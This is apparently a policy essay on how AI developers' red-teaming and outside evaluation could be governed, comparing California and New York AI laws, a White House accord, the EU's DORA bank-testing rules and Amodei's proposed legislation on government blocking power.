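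California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how their internal governance ensures they follow their own procedures. When they release a new model, they must report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. As enacted, the law does not require an outside audit, so a developer could comply while reporting very little use of outside evaluators. OpenAI uses a single document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to meet both the Californian requirements and the European code.

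California has stricter rules on who may audit a company's protection of personal data. Regulations that took effect in January 2026 require many businesses to have regular cybersecurity audits, with the first reports due in 2028. The auditor can be an employee, but not one who has helped build or run the security programme. The head of an internal audit team must report to an executive who is not directly responsible for cybersecurity, and that executive sets the auditor's pay. These rules don't cover AI release decisions, but they show that a legislature or regulator can regulate the placement of reviewers without banning employed ones.

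New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The amended law also creates a state office to oversee large developers and requires them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

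In late September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In it, the companies pledge four safety measures, including independent evaluation. The one-page accord doesn't specify how the evaluations should work, who should carry them out or what happens after a bad result. Trump has called it "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it.

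### How European banks mix their testers

European financial regulation offers an existing model for combining employed and outside testers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, supervisors select important financial firms for tests in which hackers attack the firms' live systems as real criminals would. The firms must normally run such a test at least every three years.

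A firm may use its own employees as the attackers if its supervisor approves. The supervisor must first verify that the firm has enough dedicated staff and has avoided conflicts of interest in designing and conducting the test. Even then, the firm must hire outside attackers for every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank generally supervises directly, must use outside attackers for every test.

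A firm that uses its own testers must also buy its threat intelligence (research on who might attack the firm and how) from an outside provider. The testers use this research to plan their scenarios, so outsiders influence which dangers the firm tests for even when employees carry out the attack. An AI developer could copy this rule by having an outside evaluator choose some of the claims that its red team must attack. That would reduce management's control over the scope of the work and take far less of the evaluator's time than a full review.

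The timetable would not transfer so easily. A firm that tests every three years and uses outsiders for every third test would face an outside attacker once in nine years. This is acceptable for banks partly because a supervisor watches the tests in between. AI developers have no equivalent supervisor and may release several important models in a year, so it would make more sense to schedule outside reviews by releases than by years. For instance, outsiders could review every third release, and any release that relied on a new safety argument.

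DORA sets its strictest testing rules for the largest banks, although they can best afford good testers of their own. This makes sense if its purpose is to protect people outside the bank, since the failure of a large bank's systems would hurt far more of them. By the same logic, the case against relying on employed red teams alone is strongest for the developers with the most capable models.

### Proposals for government blocking power

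In his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation that would make much of the current voluntary system mandatory. Leading developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government would be able to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Congress has not enacted these proposals.

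The 60-day wait would give outsiders time to influence a decision about internal use. A 30-day outside review would fit within it, but not within the 14 days that Anthropic now waits before using a new model in research on its successors. The power to block training would also bind all developers at once, which no company's own red team can do.

How much the government could do with such a power depends on how much it would have to prove. Earlier in the autumn, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a model's development or deployment, while overriding parts of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts Calvin's subsequent exchange with Amodei and says the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing.

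Requiring strong evidence to block a release protects developers from officials who misunderstand a model or want to punish a company. It also keeps officials from acting on the most uncertain findings, which include many of the warnings that red teams give before anything has gone wrong. For example, a few testers felt that GPT-4o was "slightly off", and that impression could not have met a high standard of evidence. A law could instead require less evidence for a short delay than for a ban. Officials could then hold a release for a few weeks because of a documented doubt from a red team or an embedded evaluator, but would need firm evidence to block it for longer.
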